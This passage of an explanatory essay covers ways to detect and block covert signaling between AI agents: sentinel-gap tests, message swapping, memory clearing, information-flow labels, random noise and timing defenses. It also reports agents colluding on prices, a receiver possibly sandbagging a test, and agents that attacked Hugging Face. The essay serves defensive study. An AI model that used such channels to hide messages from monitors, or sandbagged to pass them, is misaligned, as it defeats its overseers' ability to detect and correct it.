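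A single message cannot show a gap, because the gap is an average over messages. With 100 test messages and a known baseline, the 30-point gap in the example has a standard error of about 6 points, so it would be easy to detect. If two readers are each right about 60% of the time, a 3-point gap between them would take roughly 2,000 messages to reach two standard errors.

### Tests with known codes

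Anwar and colleagues first tried the measure on codes they had planted. They trained three versions of a small model to track a series of coin flips in writing. One used plain language, one used two codewords, and one used four. They then gave each version the others' reasoning and had it output the coin's final state.

| Receiver's code | Sentinel's code | Usable information the sentinel missed |
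|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | None | 92% |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 29% |
| Two codewords | None | 70% |
| None | None | 1% |

A sentinel with two of the four codewords missed much less than one with neither of two, although each lacked two codewords. Counting what a sentinel lacks is therefore a poor guide to how much it will miss, so the defender has to measure the misses. When the researchers made the sentinels reason for longer, the sentinels worked out more of the codewords and the gap shrank.

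The six signals in loan summaries were a harder test. To create a sentinel, the researchers trained a copy of the same base model on 1,500 ordinary summaries. It made the correct decision on 68% of other ordinary summaries, close to the maximum of about 70% possible from the applicants' finances. The receivers, which knew the signals, were right every time.

| Where the signal was | Sentinel's accuracy | Gap in points |
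|---|---|---|
| Formatting: style of headings | 48% | 52 |
| Formatting: style of lists | 66% | 34 |
| Wording: one of two near-synonyms | 73% | 28 |
| Wording: active or passive sentences | 74% | 27 |
| Content: which risks it discussed | 52% | 48 |
| Content: a favorable or unfavorable reading of the facts | 72% | 28 |

The columns are rounded separately. Every signal left a gap, including the two content signals that survived paraphrasing. A reader who relied on the finances alone would trail the receiver by about 30 points, and four of the gaps are close to that size.

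The other two gaps are larger for different reasons. The summaries with coded headings were longer and more hedged than the ones the sentinel had trained on, and it approved those applications whatever the finances were. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, so about a third of that gap came from the unfamiliar style. Rewriting did not help with the coded risks. Those summaries contained complaints about missing information, which misled the sentinel but which the receiver had learned to ignore. Anwar and colleagues count that as a real part of the gap, which seems fair.

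They also tested a signal that anyone could read. They trained a model to summarize Welsh applicants' finances warmly and English applicants' finances coldly, without mentioning nationality. The sentinel picked up the tone as easily as the receiver did, and both predicted 88% of the loan decisions correctly. There was no positive gap, so by this measure the tone is not a covert signal. But the summaries favored Welsh applicants, and a defender who checked only the gap would have passed a discriminatory lender. An ordinary content monitor that compared the tone with the figures would have had a better chance of catching it.

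### How the measurement can mislead

A sentinel that is too weak can create a gap even when the message hides nothing. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a message that is only a noisy hint about a yes-or-no question. A reader who uses the hint sensibly is right 69% of the time, and a reader who always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time, a gap of 19 points. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several sentinels, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of a code.

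A weaker sentinel can also lower the gap. In one test, a larger model and a smaller one read the same plain reasoning about school mathematics problems. The larger model's accuracy rose from 32% to 91%, and the smaller one's rose from 15% to 93%. With the smaller model as sentinel, the gap between their gains was −19 percentage points, because the smaller model gained more from ordinary help. A mismatch like that could cancel out a real signal.

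A capable sentinel may also refuse the task. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write its reasoning in a cipher, then asked sentinels to find a secret discussed in that reasoning. GPT-5 found it less often than the older GPT-4.1, largely because it often returned an empty answer. The researchers suspect that safety training made GPT-5 less likely to process enciphered text. A defender who counts refusals as failures to understand will overestimate the gap.

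The same experiment shows that the normalized gap can be misleading on its own. When the cipher training increased from 5,000 to 6,000 examples, the plain gap with GPT-5 as sentinel fell from 56 points to 24 because the receiver became much worse at recovering the secret. The normalized gap rose from 0.65 to 1.00, which could be mistaken for a much better-hidden secret, so it is safer to report both gaps.

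The auditor also has to choose the right task. In another test, the researchers enciphered the words of some mathematical reasoning but left the numbers alone. The gap was less than 1 point when the task was to solve the problem, since the numbers were enough, but 45 points when the task was to tell whether the reasoning mentioned being under evaluation. Similarly, a casino looking for card counters should test whether table talk helps a player's partner decide how much to bet, not whether it helps the partner guess the player's mood.

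Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message leaves no gap on any of them between the receiver and a reader without the shared context. But such a message must be useless to the receiver for all of those tasks, and adding a task can only reduce the number of messages that escape detection. A defender can therefore get a good deal of protection by starting with the harms that matter most.

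Delayed signals are harder to detect, because readers with and without the shared context behave the same until it is time to act. If a diplomat had been told to wait a week after the forecast before burning the codebooks, a test on the day of the broadcast would find nothing. A message may also be useful only together with something the test lacks, such as a file that exists only in the live system. Making the test resemble real use helps with missing files, but not with delayed signals.

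Finally, the receiver may deliberately do badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder here than in most tests. An honest reader gets some help from the message's ordinary content, so a receiver that ignored the message entirely would look odd. To avoid detection, it would have to perform about as well as the sentinel, and the defender can make this harder by keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels. The argument is reasonable, but a model that recognized the test and guessed the sentinel's ability could still narrow the gap between its performance and the sentinel's.

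### Replacing the message

Another kind of test keeps the receiver the same and changes the message. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two requirements for communication. Positive signaling means that a sender's messages are related to what it knows or is about to do. Positive listening means that the messages change what the receiver does. Positive signaling can occur without positive listening.

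Researchers trained pairs of small neural networks to play simple games in which each network could send the other a message before acting. The messages predicted the sender's next action, so they seemed to communicate it to the other player. The researchers then trained new pairs but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, which made communication impossible. The messages the networks originally produced predicted their actions just as well as before.

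Each player used the same network to choose its action and its message, so the message reflected the action by accident. When the researchers gave each player a separate network for messages, the relationship between message and action almost disappeared. A defender who finds that an agent's messages leak a secret still has to show that another agent is using the leaked information.

To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues kept the situation fixed, substituted different messages and recorded how the receiver's choices changed. In 89% to 99.9% of their test games, depending on the size of the game, changing the message had almost no effect on those choices.

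A defender has to compare the receiver's responses within one situation, because the same message may make it turn left in one place and right in another. Averaging over many situations can cancel out those responses and make the message look irrelevant. Replacing a message with a blank is also risky. Neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, so a blank can harm the receiver's performance even if the original message contained nothing useful. For complicated tasks, Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling replacements from the messages the sender would normally produce.

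Most honest messages are also supposed to influence the receiver, as a loan summary should influence a loan decision, so influence alone doesn't reveal a covert signal. A more telling test is to swap two messages that state the same facts. An honest receiver should usually make the same decision after either one, and a receiver that changes its decision is responding to something other than those facts.

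Swapping texts does not catch every signal. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes that agents might learn to exchange information through the number of turns they take, whatever they say. A defender who replaced the words but kept the number of turns would leave that signal intact.

### Removing the history

A defender who suspects that two agents have built up a private meaning can give the receiver the same message with its history removed. Dineen and colleagues found that a receiver with its history recovered a withheld fact from approved messages 98.8% of the time. A receiver without that history recovered it from the same messages 26.2% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance.

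Removing the shared history also removes ordinary knowledge. An agent that has forgotten three months of orders will do worse at its job even if the messages had no hidden meaning, so a drop in general performance proves little. The test is most convincing when the task is to recover something the receiver should not know, or when the defender gives the new reader all the legitimate background and withholds only the past messages.

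A fresh copy of the receiver is useful as a sentinel because it is exactly as capable as the receiver. But it has the same weights, so it also has any shared context stored in them. The right sentinel therefore depends on where the defender thinks the shared context is.

| Possible shared context | Fresh copy of the receiver | Model from before the suspect fine-tuning | Model from another family |
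|---|---|---|---|
| History or stored notes | Lacks it | Lacks it | Lacks it |
| Association planted in fine-tuning | Has it | Lacks it | Lacks it |
| Sense of what is obvious | Has it | Probably has most of it | Has some of it |

Focal points are the hardest case for this test because different models often pick the same obvious choice. Even a sentinel from another model family may decode part of the signal, so the test can understate the gap between the sentinel and the intended receiver.

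### Clearing memory and separating agents

If a reader needs the shared context to use a signal, a defender can try to keep every reader from having that context. This stops some signals from working without anyone having to detect them.

The simplest measure is to clear an agent's memory between tasks, including its stored notes as well as its context window. Otherwise the agent can read its old conventions back in. The clearing has to be frequent, because Bruner and colleagues' small groups settled on meanings for their signals quickly. The defender should keep a copy of the cleared memory, since it is the best evidence of what the agents' messages mean.

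Clearing the agents' memory also erases what they legitimately learned. For example, two agents that order stock for a warehouse might learn over a month which supplier is always late, and stop explaining every order in full. After their memories are cleared, they would repeat old mistakes and write longer messages. The defender could discard the conversation but keep useful facts, such as each supplier's average delay, in a record with fixed fields, though some of what the agents knew won't fit. Clearing memory also doesn't remove backdoors or focal points, which are in the weights.

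Separating agents is more drastic. If the agent that knows a secret never communicates with the agent that could misuse it, no private meaning can help them. But separate agents can't cooperate. They repeat each other's work and can't catch each other's mistakes, and a task that needs both the secret and the other agent's skills may become impossible. Separation also has to hold in practice, and it didn't for the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which were supposed to be working alone. Assigning partners at random is a milder measure that makes it harder for any two agents to build up a history.

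Partial separation may keep much of the benefit. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system in which an isolated model reads a document and gives the main agent only an answer of a fixed type. For example, if an agent has to check some emails and put any meeting in the calendar, the isolated model reads the emails and answers yes or no to whether there is a meeting. If the answer is yes, it extracts the date and the names, and the system passes them straight to the calendar without showing them to the main agent. The main agent receives one bit, which is still enough to carry a prearranged "go" signal. With three possible replies, it would receive at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits.

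### Labels for data derived from a secret

FIDES was built mainly to stop prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions for an agent in an email or web page. It also has a secrecy rule that is well suited to handling covert signals, because the rule ignores what a message says.

Every piece of data carries a label that lists who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces gets the readers common to all of them. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a medical report, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a budget, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary based on both:

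{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

Before an agent sends a message, the system compares the message's label with the list of recipients and blocks the message if any recipient is not allowed to read it. The system can't determine which parts of its context window a model used, so it treats all of them as used. Once an agent has read the medical report, everything it writes from that context carries the report's restrictions. It could not send Dev even a remark about the weather, regardless of how it worded the message or any agreement it had with Dev.

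Costa and colleagues also describe a looser rule that lets an agent send secret data anywhere if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision, on the assumption that the transfer is then intentional. This makes sense in their setting because they consider outsiders who tamper with an agent's inputs and assume that the model itself is trustworthy. A defender who suspects the model of colluding has to apply the strict rule.

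Even the strict rule covers only the data that an agent sends. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see which tools an agent uses, and in what order, may still learn something about the secrets behind those decisions. Their guarantee also excludes timing. Preventing leaks through tool use would require forbidding an agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading anything secret, which they consider too restrictive for practical use.

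Labels can be expensive. The table gives the share of tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

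These figures overstate how much the secrecy rule hurts performance, because most of the losses came from other rules that prevent untrusted text from steering the agent. The travel column is the most informative, because many of its tasks used tools that had to obey only the secrecy rule, and no task required breaking it. The ordinary agent did about as well on these tasks with the rules as without them. FIDES did worse because GPT-4o often mishandled its extra mechanisms, but with OpenAI's stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Secrecy labels therefore seem to reduce performance little when a job doesn't require secret data to reach new people, but when a job does require this, the labels block the useful cooperation along with the covert signal.

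Some of the lost work is recoverable. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built an agent on top of FIDES that knows the rules and labels and can plan around them. Without human help, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer human approvals. Part of the reduction in approvals comes from asking better questions. If an email from an untrusted source contains ten errands, the agent can ask the user once whether to trust the email instead of asking about each errand.

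Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for secrets because whether it is right to reveal something depends heavily on the situation. Their agent instead asks a person to approve each transfer that the rules would block. That is sensible, but a person who approves a message because the text looks harmless is acting as a content monitor and can miss a covert signal. The approver should decide whether the recipient is allowed to know the secret, and refuse if not, however innocent the message looks.

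## What can randomization prevent or reveal?

Hopper and colleagues recount that some wartime postal censors deleted innocent-looking sentences, or whole paragraphs, at random, hoping to remove any signal a letter might contain. A sender who knows that a censor always rewrites greetings can put the signal somewhere else, but cannot know in advance which sentences a random deletion will remove.

Randomization can also help a defender find a signal. If a coin toss decides whether an agent receives a message, the agent's circumstances will be the same on average in both cases, so a difference in its behavior that is too large to be luck must come from the message.

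### How much noise a signal can survive

Suppose an agent signals through a series of two-way choices, such as which of two synonyms to use, and a defender flips each choice with probability *p*. By the same formula as for an imperfect paraphraser, the capacity of each choice is then

1 − *H*(*p*) = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

| Choices flipped | Capacity of each choice | Choices needed per hidden bit |
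|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 11% | 0.50 bits | 2 |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 5.3 |
| 40% | 0.029 bits | 34 |
| 45% | 0.007 bits | 138 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

Randomly flipping 11% of the choices halves the capacity. Flipping half of them reduces it to zero, because what the receiver sees then doesn't depend on what the sender chose.

If the defender flips fewer than half of the choices, repetition still gets a message through, as it does with a partial paraphrase. When the defender flips 11% of choices and the receiver goes by the majority, a yes or no arrives wrong 11% of the time with one copy, 3.4% with three and 1.1% with five. The last column of the table gives the best that any code can do over a long message. Hopper and colleagues note that only a warden with unlimited freedom to alter messages is sure to stop hidden communication, since he can replace each letter with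 a new one drawn from ordinary correspondence, which destroys the original letter along with anything hidden in it.

Partial noise still helps the defender because it forces the sender to repeat the signal. A sender who needs 34 choices for each hidden bit has to write far more text, which gives a detector that pools messages more evidence, provided it reads the originals and not the altered versions. Anderson and Petitcolas also describe a trade-off for senders, in which spreading each hidden bit over several choices makes the signal harder to detect but easier to destroy. If a bit depends on five choices and the defender flips 11% of all choices, all five arrive intact only 56% of the time.

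### Deleting and shuffling

Random deletion disrupts a signal less than random flipping does if the reader can see the gaps. When a censor blacks out half the sentences, the reader knows which ones are missing, and the rest still carry whatever they carried before. Deletion that leaves no gaps does more damage because the reader may no longer know the original positions of the remaining sentences.

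Anderson and Petitcolas used this effect against hidden copyright marks in sound recordings. They randomly deleted a small share of the sound samples and duplicated about as many others, which confused a typical marking scheme. In classical music, they could delete or duplicate one sample in 500 without anyone in their laboratory hearing a difference. A text signal that depends on counting sentences should be similarly fragile, unlike one that depends on a single recognizable phrase.

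Text is also less redundant than a recording. If a system deletes each sentence of a 20-sentence report with a probability of 5%, the report has a 64% chance of losing at least one sentence, which could be the one containing the warning.

Shuffling a list does less harm when its order doesn't matter. The order of five items can carry log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits, and a fresh random shuffle removes all of them. A fixed order also removes them, but shuffling can give each reader a different order. This helps because models trying to choose the same option often pick the first one listed. Two agents that see the same shuffled list can still match this way.

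Shuffling the options separately for each agent removes only the focal points that depend on position. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), each language-model agent saw its options in a new random order at every turn. The agents still converged on a common choice by remembering which names had worked.

### Noise in timing

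An agent can also signal by choosing when to act. Security engineers have worked on such timing channels for decades, mostly between programs that share a computer. Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* describes one in which two programs share a connection to memory. In each millisecond, the first program either floods the connection or leaves it idle, and the second detects whether its own requests slow down. The channel can carry more than 1,000 bits per second between programs that are not supposed to communicate.

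The designers of a secure operating system for VAX computers responded with "fuzzy time". The system held back every event that a program could use as a clock and delivered these events only at random moments, 20 milliseconds apart on average. The designers put the remaining capacity at under 10 bits per second because they had managed to send no more than that in trials. Gray points out that a successful transmission shows only that the capacity is at least the rate achieved, and that an attacker may be cleverer than the testers. Trostle (1993) then modeled the system in *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System* and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second.

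Gray's own proposal uses randomness in a way that is easier to analyze. Every 10 milliseconds, a random bit decides whether the programs compete for the connection as usual or take fixed turns. During fixed turns, neither program can affect the other's speed. The channel's capacity is therefore almost proportional to the share of time the programs spend competing, from just under 700 bits per second if they always compete to zero if they never do. The drawback is that during fixed turns, a single busy program can't use the turns that others leave empty. Gray also warns that random delays lose much of their value if an attacker can predict the random numbers, and the same applies to every measure in this section.

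Later engineers moved away from noise. *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2011) describes a "network pump" that delays each data packet by a random time, and reports that this reduces covert channels without closing them. Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014), in *The Last Mile*, explain that cutting a channel's capacity by more than a factor of ten takes so much noise that the whole system slows down badly. They prefer to make the timing the same whatever the secret is, for example by holding every server response until a set time has passed. When they tried this on a known leak in encryption software, it worked better than the software's own fix and added 10 microseconds of delay instead of 60.

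The same choice arises with AI agents. Suppose an agent replies after 1 second to mean no and after 10 seconds to mean yes, and the defender adds a random delay of up to a minute. From one reply, the receiver can guess the answer correctly 57.5% of the time. But if the agent repeats the answer in a hundred replies, the receiver can average the delays and guess correctly more than 99% of the time. If the defender instead releases every reply exactly two minutes after the request, the timing reveals nothing, as long as every reply is ready by then. The evidence comes from theory and ordinary computer systems, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the kind of program.

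### Changing partners

If 20 agents change partners at random for every job, any two of them work together only about once in 19 jobs. They have little chance to build a private history, and a pair that has already agreed on a code would seldom get to use it. Random pairing doesn't prevent agents that are copies of the same model from using context stored in their weights, since every copy has the same context.

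Researchers have tested random pairing on language models, and it does not stop conventions from forming. Ashery and colleagues put 24 agents in a group and repeatedly drew two at random. Each had to pick one of ten names and scored if the other picked the same one. The agents remembered only their last five turns, and their instructions did not mention a wider group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one name by the fifteenth round, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. (Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that models may simply know this game from their training data. That is a fair objection to calling the convention spontaneous, though it would be no comfort to a defender whose agents had read the same data.)

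Random pairing may even speed up agreement on a common convention. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated large populations playing a two-word version of the game. The simulated agents followed the responses that an earlier study had recorded from four models for every possible short history of the game. Compared with keeping the same few neighbors, changing neighbors before every turn sped up agreement in 31 of 42 combinations of model and word pair and slowed it in 3. This is probably because agents with fixed neighbors settle on local habits that conflict with those of other agents.

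A defender should worry most about those local habits. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 games with groups of 16 agents on fixed networks. More competing conventions survived in networks with tight clusters or central go-betweens than in evenly connected ones. A convention that only four agents use is close to a private code. The defender can much more easily learn one that the whole group uses, by reading any agent's past turns or adding its own agent to the group. So random pairing is better at exposing conventions than at preventing them.

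Changing how agents are paired can also show whether a behavior depends on a shared history. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations with the word pair "young" and "old", Llama agents always reached agreement in two kinds of sparse network where their neighbors stayed fixed. They never reached agreement when their neighbors changed every turn, at any of the four population sizes. Each agent had the same number of neighbors in both cases, so the agreement must have depended on meeting the same neighbors repeatedly. A defender could run the same comparison on agents that seem to cooperate suspiciously well.

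It is less clear that changing partners makes models less willing to cooperate. People in one experiment cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) gave five small models a similar game, and cooperation fell by at most five percentage points. Two of the models cooperated more when told that their partners would change. This is weak evidence, because the study simulated changing partners with an agent that had no memory and so could not retaliate for earlier rounds.

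### Mixing model families

When agents make a single choice without feedback, mixing model families weakens the focal points that copies of one model share. It has done much less to prevent high prices in simulated markets, where agents can watch one another over many rounds.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four language-model agents set prices for competing products over 200 rounds without communicating. The models were the cheapest versions from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Lee measured tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement, as the share of a monopoly's extra profit that the agents earned. Markets with four copies of Claude earned 79% of that profit, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets earned none of it because their prices drifted too high even for a monopoly.

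On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected from their members' single-model markets, because Gemini opened with a high price and the others stayed close to it. Only the market with one agent from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), some differences between agents weakened collusion, but combining a large model with a small one could strengthen it because the small model followed the large one's price.

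Everyone can see a price, so these agents could learn from each other's moves without a covert signal or a shared sense of what is obvious. A defender who mixes families should therefore test mixtures to choose one, and should expect the benefit to shrink the longer the same agents interact.

### Randomizing delivery

A defender can use randomization to test whether messages influence an agent in ways they shouldn't. Suppose one agent sends notes to another, which then chooses between two suppliers. For each job, the system randomly delivers the note, replaces it with one that another model wrote from the same facts, or withholds it. The most informative comparison is between delivered notes and replacements, because both are based on the same facts. If the second agent's choices differ between these two conditions, the original notes could contain a covert signal, but the replacements could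 also be badly written.

Without randomization, the defender could easily mistake a correlation for a signal. For example, the first agent may write longer notes on busy days, when the second agent would choose the faster supplier anyway. The length of the notes would then predict the choice without affecting it.

The number of jobs needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the second agent chooses the first supplier with probability *p*₁ after a replacement and *p*₂ after the original. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none, each arm of the experiment needs about

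*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

cases.

| After a replacement | After the original | Cases in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 17 |
| 50% | 75% | 55 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,562 |
| 50% | 51% | about 39,000 |

Distinguishing a 50% rate from a 60% rate takes 385 cases in each arm, or 770 jobs in total. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, which makes rare signals a serious problem. If a signal shifts the choice by ten points but only one note in ten carries it, the average shift is one point, and the defender needs about 39,000 cases in each arm.

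The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If the agents remember earlier jobs, withholding a note on Monday can change what happens on Tuesday, so the defender should clear the agents' memories between jobs or randomize whole projects. If the defender suspects a signal that depends on the agents' history, randomizing projects is better, because clearing their memories would hide the signal.

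Measuring a channel's capacity directly can mislead in a similar way. With a limited sample, a channel that carries no information can appear to carry some, because two samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly. After applying one countermeasure, Cock and colleagues measured 27 bits per second. They calculated that sampling error alone could account for up to 15, so some of the leak was probably real.

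Randomized delivery relies on well-established statistics, and Lowe and colleagues' experiments with small neural networks showed why replacing messages is worthwhile. Its use on language-model agents doing real work is still mostly a proposal. Withholding or replacing notes also deprives some jobs of their best information, so a defender would probably want to start in a test system.

### A signal used only once

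These methods work best on channels that agents use repeatedly. Tokyo broadcast "west wind clear" in a single news program, so the Americans had no sample to compare. Randomly blocking messages would not have helped much either. The forecast was read four times, so if a censor had deleted half of all phrases at random, at least one reading would still have got through 94% of the time. A trigger that appears only once is easier to delete, but a system that randomly blocks 5% of messages stops it only 5% of the time.

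If the receiver is an AI agent, a defender can sometimes create the missing sample. If the defender has saved the agent's weights, memory and surroundings, it can restart copies from the same moment, give some the suspect message and others a replacement, and compare what they do. A few dozen runs would reveal a trigger that changes the agent's behavior nearly every time. The defender could run this test before delivering any message that might set off something irreversible, such as a large payment. Running the receiver dozens of times for each message would take too much computation for ordinary traffic, and a short test would still miss a delayed signal.
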